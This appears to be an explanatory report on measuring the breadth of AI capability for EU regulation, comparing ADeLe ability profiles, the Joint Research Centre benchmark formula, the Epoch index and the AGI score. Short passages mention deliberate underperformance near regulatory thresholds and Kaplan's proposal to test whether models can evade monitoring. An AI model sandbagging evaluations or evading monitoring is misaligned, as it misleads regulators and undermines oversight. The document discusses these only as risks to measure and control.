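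The ten they leave out are memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, planning and acting, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, modelling other minds, and metacognition (which includes judging how confident to be in one's own answers). They kept the list short partly to reduce the burden on testers, and they say other selections may be defensible.

The selection leaves out visual and auditory processing, so none of the remaining abilities specifically requires images or sound. It also leaves out planning, although planning is central to models that work through long assignments. Burden and colleagues reply that benchmarks cover acting toward a goal indirectly, because they test whether a model completes the tasks it is given.

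The ADeLe Team, which developed the measuring method that the framework uses, found that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important if researchers then test which ones predict performance. This gives some reassurance about the list of 14, but less about the four, because Burden and colleagues chose those by judgement.

Before any testing, the framework excludes models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, whether through text, speech or a few demonstrations. It would exclude a chess program, for example. Evaluators must also decide in advance which tools the remaining models may use and give every model the same ones, because a tool such as a calculator can make up for poor arithmetic.

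### How ADeLe turns answers into ability scores

The measuring method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The four researchers who wrote the Joint Research Centre framework also worked on ADeLe, and one of them, Hernández-Orallo, sits on the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office.

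Before rating models, ADeLe rates each of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge of different fields, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

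A rubric describes each level. In spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales run from elementary school to graduate study.

Scoring so many questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings, so a language model produced them. The main rater was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compare its ratings with human ones and try two other models as raters.

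To find a model's score for logical reasoning, evaluators test the model on the whole collection and sort the questions by their logical reasoning level. They discard any question that has a higher rating on another scale, because the model might get it wrong for reasons unrelated to logic. They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a score of 4 should answer about half of the level 4 questions correctly.

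Repeating this for each scale gives an ability profile, which evaluators can compare with the demands of a new question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strong third ability doesn't make up for that.

Scores like these are informative about breadth only if they carry over to untested tasks. To check this, the researchers trained a program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. The program's score was how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so chance would give 0.5. According to the ADeLe Team, the score for GPT-4o was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks left out of the program's training. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1,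 it fell from 0.85 to 0.81. These small drops are good evidence that the ratings capture something that different tasks have in common. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives "~88% accuracy" on new tasks, but that is probably the 0.88 ranking score for familiar tasks.

ADeLe also helps explain why task labels are a poor guide to breadth. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the ones they measured according to ADeLe's ratings. For nine of them, including the LSAT, the law school admission test, the two lists had nothing in common. Some of that mismatch may come from ADeLe's own definitions, but it suggests that a model with good scores on 14 differently named tests hasn't necessarily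 shown 14 different abilities.

Benchmark designers can also make a test harder without demanding more of any ability. If they put ten simple additions in one question and require all ten answers to be right, models will fail more often even though each addition is no harder. ADeLe records this as extra length, not as a greater demand for quantitative reasoning.

ADeLe has trouble with very uneven models, a problem described in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* (2026). Suppose a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 natural science, and a model has a 6 in mathematics and a 1 in science. The model will probably fail because of the science, but ADeLe counts the failure against its mathematics and discards the question when calculating its science score. This is a serious flaw because a measure of generality should identify uneven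 models.

### What the levels mean in human terms

A regulator can't say that a score of 4 is competent until that score has a meaning outside the scale. Burden and colleagues propose "human norming", which ties each level to the share of people who can answer questions at that level. One person in 1,000 would be able to answer a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 4 question.

Some researchers argue that comparing a model with the average person isn't enough. Suppose everyone gets 50% on one test, while scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average is 50% on both, but a model that gets 40% on each does worse than everyone on the first test and better than two fifths of people on the second.

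Norming the lower levels is practical, because a few dozen answers per question and hundreds of questions per ability are enough. At level 5, evaluators would need around 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer to one question. Burden and colleagues suggest estimating the higher levels by extending the curve from the middle ones, or recruiting experts for the hardest questions and allowing for the bias this introduces. Evaluators would also have to choose which group of people to compare models with, since scientists and the general public would give very different results for a physics question.

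Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried a cheaper method. They took published results from school and reasoning tests and asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on the same questions. To check the method, they had the models estimate the results of all test-takers from those of one group, such as younger people. This worked well on a set of reasoning tests, where GPT-5 was off by three percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the group's unadjusted results, so the adjustment evidently made things worse on that test.

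Their estimates for the world population are therefore rough, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considers them too fragile to use, but they still suggest a problem with the scales. Each level was supposed to have about a tenth as many people succeed as the level below it. Romero and colleagues estimate that the number falls by a factor of about 17 per level for attention and 5 for knowledge, and that it stays almost the same for comprehension and expression. If this is even roughly right, level 4 in attention is much rarer than level 4 in comprehension. Attention and comprehension are both among the four abilities in the Joint Research Centre framework, so an average of the four would combine quantities in different units.

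### Averages, thresholds and pass rules

One way to turn a model's scores for each ability into a yes or no is to average them and compare the result with a threshold. The type of average determines how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. For a hypothetical model with scores of 6 and 2, the arithmetic mean is 4, the geometric mean (the square root of 6 × 2) is about 3.46, and the harmonic mean (2 divided by the sum of 1/6 and 1/2) is 3. At a threshold of 4, this model would pass only with the arithmetic mean.

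Burden and colleagues tried all three on 15 language models. They hadn't carried out the human norming, so these are plain ADeLe levels. Eight of the results are:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
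| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of average hardly matters here because none of these models is very uneven on the chosen abilities, but the threshold greatly changes how many pass. By the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

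Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they write favourably about 4.0, which they say appears to capture the models that users and experts intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is below 4.0 on all three of their averages, and the highest threshold it passes is 3.75, since they tested in steps of 0.25. A threshold of 4.0 would include a text model with 14 billion weights but exclude GPT-4o, which handles images and sound as well as text, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 29 times the size of that text model.

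The small model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1, a technique called distillation. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering do especially well in logic, quantitative reasoning, and learning and abstraction, while scores for knowledge depend mostly on size. The framework includes all of those reasoning abilities and none of the five knowledge scales, which explains the small model's success. It tests a small reasoning model on its strengths and doesn't penalize its gaps in knowledge. Whether this is a fault depends on what "a wide range of tasks" means. Someone who wants help with tax law, medicine and local history needs a model with knowledge of all three.

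A regulator could set a threshold for each ability and count the passes instead of averaging the scores. If a model has to pass on every ability, a single weakness disqualifies it. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three passes out of four, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses. This rule might let GPT-4o qualify at a threshold of 4.0. The small gaps between its three averages imply that at least one of its scores was above 4.0, but they don't show how many were.

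Their own trial of pass rules doesn't quite match that suggestion, because it uses six scores instead of four, splitting comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. Passing three out of six is much easier than passing three out of four, so a regulator would have to settle the list of scores before choosing the number of passes.

Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to adjust their models slightly. A developer whose model would score 4.02 might weaken it before the test so that it scores a few hundredths of a point lower. Burden and colleagues recommend controls against deliberate underperformance, but acknowledge that small differences near the threshold are hard to handle fairly.

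### Why extra modalities earn almost nothing

The framework uses only a model's best modality, so an extra one can raise the score only if the model does better in it than in all the others. A version of GPT-4o with the same text skill but no image or sound input would also score 3.90.

The rule suits a test of reasoning and avoids arguments about whether a screenshot of a paragraph counts as text or as an image. It is also fair to models that don't use text, because they can show the same abilities in speech or pictures if evaluators build suitable tests.

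The drawback is that the framework doesn't distinguish a text model from one that can also read X-rays, transcribe meetings and edit video, although the second can perform more tasks. This makes it less suited to testing the EU definition, because the recital on large generative models links their variety of outputs to their wide range of tasks. These skills would be hard to measure with ADeLe anyway. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later study that reuses the collection, describes all of its 16,108 items as textual. To test a speech model, an evaluator would have to convert the questions and check that they were still equally hard.

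### Newer models and the top of the scale

The models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since analysed ADeLe scores for 21 models, including newer ones, and found steady progress on every scale. On each scale, at least one model now exceeds level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, level 5 means graduate-level knowledge or beyond. On the scale for length, it means a task that would take a fully competent person at least 16 hours.

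The lab also used results from 183 TIMSS questions to place 13- and 14-year-olds on the scales. Where a comparison was possible, the best language models overtook a student in roughly the top fifth between mid-2023 and mid-2024. This comparison is more reliable than the estimates for the world population because it uses real students' results.

Scores above 5 are less certain because no question in the current collection is rated above 5. A very strong model's curve crosses 50% beyond the last data point, so its score depends on how often it gets questions well below its limit wrong. The 21 models don't include any version of Claude, and none of them used tools, so the results probably understate what the leading models could do at the time.

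Despite this, ADeLe can still separate general-purpose models from others, since a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above the threshold. But the threshold becomes harder to justify, because the category may include far more developers than lawmakers intended if small models pass easily. Burden and colleagues, who designed their framework to last about two years, suggest recalibrating the threshold periodically. That would suit the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. It suits the definition of a general-purpose model less well, because such a model only has to be competent, however good the latest models are.

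### The bias toward tasks that are easy to score

Every measure of breadth covers only tasks that someone has found a way to score, and some tasks are much easier to score than others. Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key, and Zhou and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks now use them. The format also makes questions easier to answer, because a model can guess. ADeLe records how guessable each question is, but it doesn't cover the kinds of work that the original benchmarks left out. Its 63 tasks are mostly exam subjects, mathematics, chemistry problems, medical calculations and puzzles about dates, whereas O*NET's broader activities include coaching and assisting others.

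The bias also affects the abilities that the Joint Research Centre framework measures. After ADeLe discards the questions that demand more of some other ability, 3,286 questions remain for logical reasoning and only 290 for verbal expression, the fewest for any of the 18 scales, according to the ADeLe Team's charts. One of the five levels of verbal expression has a single question. A model's score for verbal expression therefore depends on a small sample, even though producing ideas, stories and explanations is a large part of what people use language models for.

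Open-ended work can be scored, but scoring it takes a lot of expert work. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which needs about 70 expert-written criteria for each result, has only 200 tasks. ADeLe could include 16,108 questions because other people had already written the questions and the answers.

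## Whether one score can stand for general capability

Building an ability profile takes thousands of rated questions, and a regulator still has to turn its many scores into one decision. A single score would be simpler and might be enough, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview beats Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. If every pair of models differed this consistently, any one benchmark would rank them all correctly.

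Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people over a century ago. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. Psychologists call whatever accounts for this correlation between test scores a general factor. Researchers disagree about whether AI models have a general factor stable enough to measure, and about how much it would reveal about breadth.

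### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis replaces many related scores with a few numbers while losing as little information as possible. Suppose 30 models take a mathematics test and a programming test, and each model is a point on a graph, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its programming score on the vertical axis. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud from bottom left to top right.

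The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out. A model's position along that line is a single number that can replace its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and, in this example, separates models that are unusually good at mathematics for their overall level from those unusually good at programming.

Analysts usually standardise the scores first, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate. With two standardised tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, where r is the correlation between the tests. That is 90% when the correlation is 0.8 and 50% when it is 0, which is no more than either test accounts for alone.

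The method works the same way with more benchmarks, although the scores can no longer be plotted. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and found that three components accounted for 97% of the variance in benchmark results. These components correlated with tests of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Within some model families, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the components by roughly the same amount.

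### The Joint Research Centre's formula

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned this finding into a test that a regulator could use to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which EU law defines by comparison with the most advanced models. They wrote their paper, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

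They collected results for 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond contains questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels of a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues standardised the results and kept only the first component, which they interpret as general capability. With benchmark scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, it gives this formula:

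Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. A score of 0 is the average of the 33 models, and possible scores range from −5.25 to 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it varied least, so each percentage point counts for more. After standardisation, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally (23% to 26% each), so a plain average of the four would give a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version that works much like a plain average.

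GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks, in the order of the formula. This gives

1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25 = 0.978

GPT-4o's published score is 0.993, but putting its results into the printed formula gives 0.98. The difference is small enough to come from the rounding of the printed weights. However, Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as their example of a borderline model and set the threshold at its score, 0.99, so a developer using the printed formula would conclude that GPT-4o falls short. An official version of the formula would need weights with more decimal places.

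Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, counting GPT-4o itself. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
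| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. If the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 25%, so the benchmarks clearly have a lot in common. A figure of 69% implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between them. But the formula keeps only the first component, so it drops nearly a third of the variation. Some of this loss is visible in the table, where o1-preview has a higher total than o1-mini but scores 15 points lower in mathematics.

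### Cut-offs and updates

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money on models that are clearly too weak, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in three steps. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro are excluded first. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this second step are run on the remaining benchmarks and given a total score. The percentages are illustrative, and the wording leaves it unclear whether failing one of the second-step tests is enough to exclude a model or whether it has to fail both. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would fail GPQA-diamond and narrowly pass MATH-level-5.

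The cut-offs also fix a weakness in the formula, although Hobbhahn and colleagues present them as a way to save effort. Because the formula adds scores together, a model with full marks on three benchmarks and zero on GPQA-diamond would get 1.63, well above the threshold. The 40% cut-off would exclude this model if failing either test is enough to rule a model out. Minimum scores like these do more than the total to ensure that a model is competent in several fields.

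The recommended set of benchmarks extends the one in the worked example with parts of SWE-Bench-verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person over three days. They also suggest dropping a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.

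They recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. By July 2025 they already considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o, which they had used for data from February. The weights would change whenever the benchmarks did, so a score of 2 might not mean the same thing from one round to the next.

Deliberate underperformance is also a problem, since a model scoring 1.05 could fall below the threshold by losing just two percentage points on GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would let the regulator's own result override the developer's if it is substantially better. They also expect developers to avoid low scores, which look bad to customers.

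### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on their data by changing the data and measuring the effect with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of all pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that switch, so 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs that switch.

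| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 points in the benchmark scores | 0.97 | 2% |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 | 4% |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 3% to 4% |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 6% to 10% |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 | 1% |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 | 9% |

For random errors of 10 points, they print two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining which is right.

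These results support the ranking as a whole, but they are less reassuring about models near the threshold. With these weights, random errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark, which Hobbhahn and colleagues consider large, typically move a model's total by about 0.13. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.05 apart, so much smaller errors could reverse their order. The o3-mini model is more than two points above the threshold, so its status would be safe.

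The faults in the actual data are also more serious than random errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored about 4.5 points higher. In a real scheme, this fault would have exempted one of the strongest models of early 2025. Another entry gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. That score is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the estimates the researchers used to fill in missing results.

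Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. Rigor matters here because every model's results help set the averages and weights, so a few bad results at the bottom of the table can shift the scores of models at the top.

### Four benchmarks, one modality

All four benchmarks consist of text, so the score does not measure breadth across modalities, and GPT-4o again gets no credit for accepting images and sound. The two extra benchmarks in the recommended set would hardly change this, because they cover programming and machine learning.

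Adding a visual benchmark such as MMMU-Pro would create a new problem, because a text-only model couldn't take it. A regulator could give the model zero, which would make the total depend partly on which modalities the model can handle. Or it could estimate the missing result from the other scores, as Hobbhahn and colleagues did for gaps in their table, but that would credit the model with a visual ability it doesn't have.

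### Indices that join many benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre method also needs every model to take the same tests, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Old models get almost nothing right on new tests, and new models get almost everything right on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. Their formula is

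score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope (α). On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts a score of about 39% for GPT-4o, which has an estimated capability of 1.77, and about 79% for GPT-5, which has an estimated capability of 2.65. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks.

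Epoch AI, where three of the researchers work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now uses 41 benchmarks. The index's scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Unlike the Joint Research Centre's four benchmarks, the 38 in the original paper include some that require vision, such as VideoMME, a test of video understanding. But the index uses only the scores that exist, so a missing VideoMME score doesn't lower a text-only model's result. The index therefore doesn't measure how many modalities a model can handle.

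Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal test, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the models' developers have different priorities. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

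The index also depends on what counts as one task. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers haven't changed.

Totals still hide differences between the leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On Epoch's software engineering index, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A customer who chose a programming assistant by the total would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

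The two-point lead may not mean much, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an uncertainty interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to better justify its uncertainty estimates, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

Other indices show the same unevenness. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. It beats Fable 5.2 at building 3D scenes and at robotics, but does worse on factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems. A high overall score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's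 index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A number from training

Developers have another candidate for a single score, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The test data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures cover a narrower range of text than "general" suggests.

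Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but argues that loss can't serve as a limit on its own. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code. The evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

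| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones, and outsiders can't check how broad its index is.

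Kaplan proposes tracking a general index after training alongside two more specific measurements: whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So even an advocate of a general score wants separate tests for the abilities that matter most to safety. Kaplan concedes, in a passage quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that companies could manipulate an index like Epoch's too, though this would cost them more than manipulating loss.

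### A total that counts vision and hearing

Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues built their score differently in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. As the ADeLe Team notes, they base their categories on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and calculate a percentage from them. There are ten categories, each worth 10% of the total. The paper scores two models:

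| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

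The AGI score counts vision and hearing as separate domains, so a model that handles only text can't get more than 80%. These two domains account for ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, all of which the Joint Research Centre formula would have missed. This makes the AGI score a better measure of breadth across modalities, but it still doesn't cover everything a multimodal model does. For example, editing a video involves more than seeing and hearing.

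The weights come from judgement instead of statistics. Equal weights are easy to understand and don't change when new models appear, but nothing in the data shows that speed matters as much as general knowledge. The total also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so only a score of 100% guarantees that a model has no gaps. A model with full marks in six domains and zero in the other four would get 60%, slightly more than GPT-5.

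The ADeLe Team's objection is more technical. The percentage doesn't place models and tasks on common scales of difficulty, as ADeLe does, so the team thinks it doesn't predict very well whether a model will succeed at a new task.

### The dispute over a general factor

The ADeLe Team also rejects using statistical methods to derive a single score. Principal component analysis and factor analysis detect abilities only through differences between models. If nearly all the models of one generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains little of the variation, so the analysis doesn't find it. For example, a set of models that can't process sound might produce a very strong general factor on text benchmarks, and the result wouldn't show that they all lacked this ability.

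The team argues that psychologists can rely on factor analysis because the structure of human abilities is stable and researchers spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. AI researchers have neither advantage, because models change every few months and most benchmark collections are small and weighted toward a few subjects.

Published results conflict, as this would predict. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch found two components, the second of which distinguished models that were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because this combination was common in Claude models. The ADeLe Team makes the same objection to the Epoch index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes.

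The team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged. Performance can still be quite uneven when the first component explains 69% of the variance. Much of the jaggedness may also be within benchmarks, where a model fails an easy question and passes a harder one, and an analysis of total scores can't detect that. But this strengthens the team's practical point that a single score hides unevenness.

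Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found between one and three main factors and that both models and benchmarks keep changing. Their proposal can still work because a regulator applying the EU definition of high-impact capabilities needs to know which models match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time, not how many abilities models have. A ranking that is accurate near the threshold is enough for that. Hobbhahn and colleagues reason similarly when they decide against requiring the best possible scaffold for agent tests, since they need only the relative differences between models.

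This answers the complaint about unstable scales fairly well. If a regulator tests all the models on the same benchmarks in each six-month round, it doesn't matter much that scores from different rounds aren't comparable. It answers the complaint about unevenness less well, because the choice of benchmarks matters most for models near the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, is ahead of GPT-4o by 0.11 only because it is much better at mathematics. Without MATH-level-5, and with the other weights unchanged, GPT-4o would be ahead.

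A regulator could therefore use a single score for clear cases, such as o3-mini on one side and Llama 3.1 8B, at −1.80, on the other. The regulator would have to look at the separate abilities of a model like Mistral Large, and also test it on images and sound if the decision depends on them.

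## How the ability to learn a new task is tested

Benchmark totals and ability profiles describe what a model can already do, but not how well it would learn a new task, such as filling in a form that a hospital introduced last week. This adaptability is one of the criteria the European Commission can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The ability to learn new tasks is hard to test because few tasks are certain to be new to a model that has processed much of the internet.

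### What changes when a model learns

A model can learn some tasks from an instruction alone, without seeing an example. Researchers call this zero-shot learning. The wording of the instruction can affect how well the model does. Uuk and colleagues mention that researchers improved language models' results by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

A user can also put a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). A shop with its own categories of complaint might show the model ten sorted complaints and then ask it to sort another. Both methods are forms of in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation.

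A scaffold can make the learning last longer by saving notes. If a model loses a game by touching a red tile, it can write this down, and the scaffold can add the note to the prompt for the next attempt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects are permanent, but it takes data and computing power. Developers usually do it before a test, but some programs do it during the test, which is called test-time training. A team used test-time training to score 53.5% in a 2024 puzzle competition that had been very hard for earlier programs.

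A model may be good at one of these forms of learning and poor at another, so a test result applies only to the forms the test allowed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats learning and autonomy as separate properties of an agent. A model could learn quickly from a teacher and still need help at every step, so researchers separately measure how long a task it can finish unaided.

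### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the best-known tests of adaptability, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. For a single task, the core of the formula is

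efficiency = difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty is how much of the solution the learner has to work out beyond what the practice material shows. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the learner had at the start, and experience is how much relevant new information it got from practice. The full formula sets a target skill level and averages over many tasks and possible courses of practice.

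Suppose Asha and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins six games in ten against the same opponent. Asha needs 20 practice games and Ben needs 200. In made-up units, the game's difficulty is 120, each practice game counts as 1, and each player's prior knowledge is 20. Asha's efficiency is 120 ÷ (20 + 20) = 3 and Ben's is 120 ÷ (20 + 200) ≈ 0.55, although they now play equally well.

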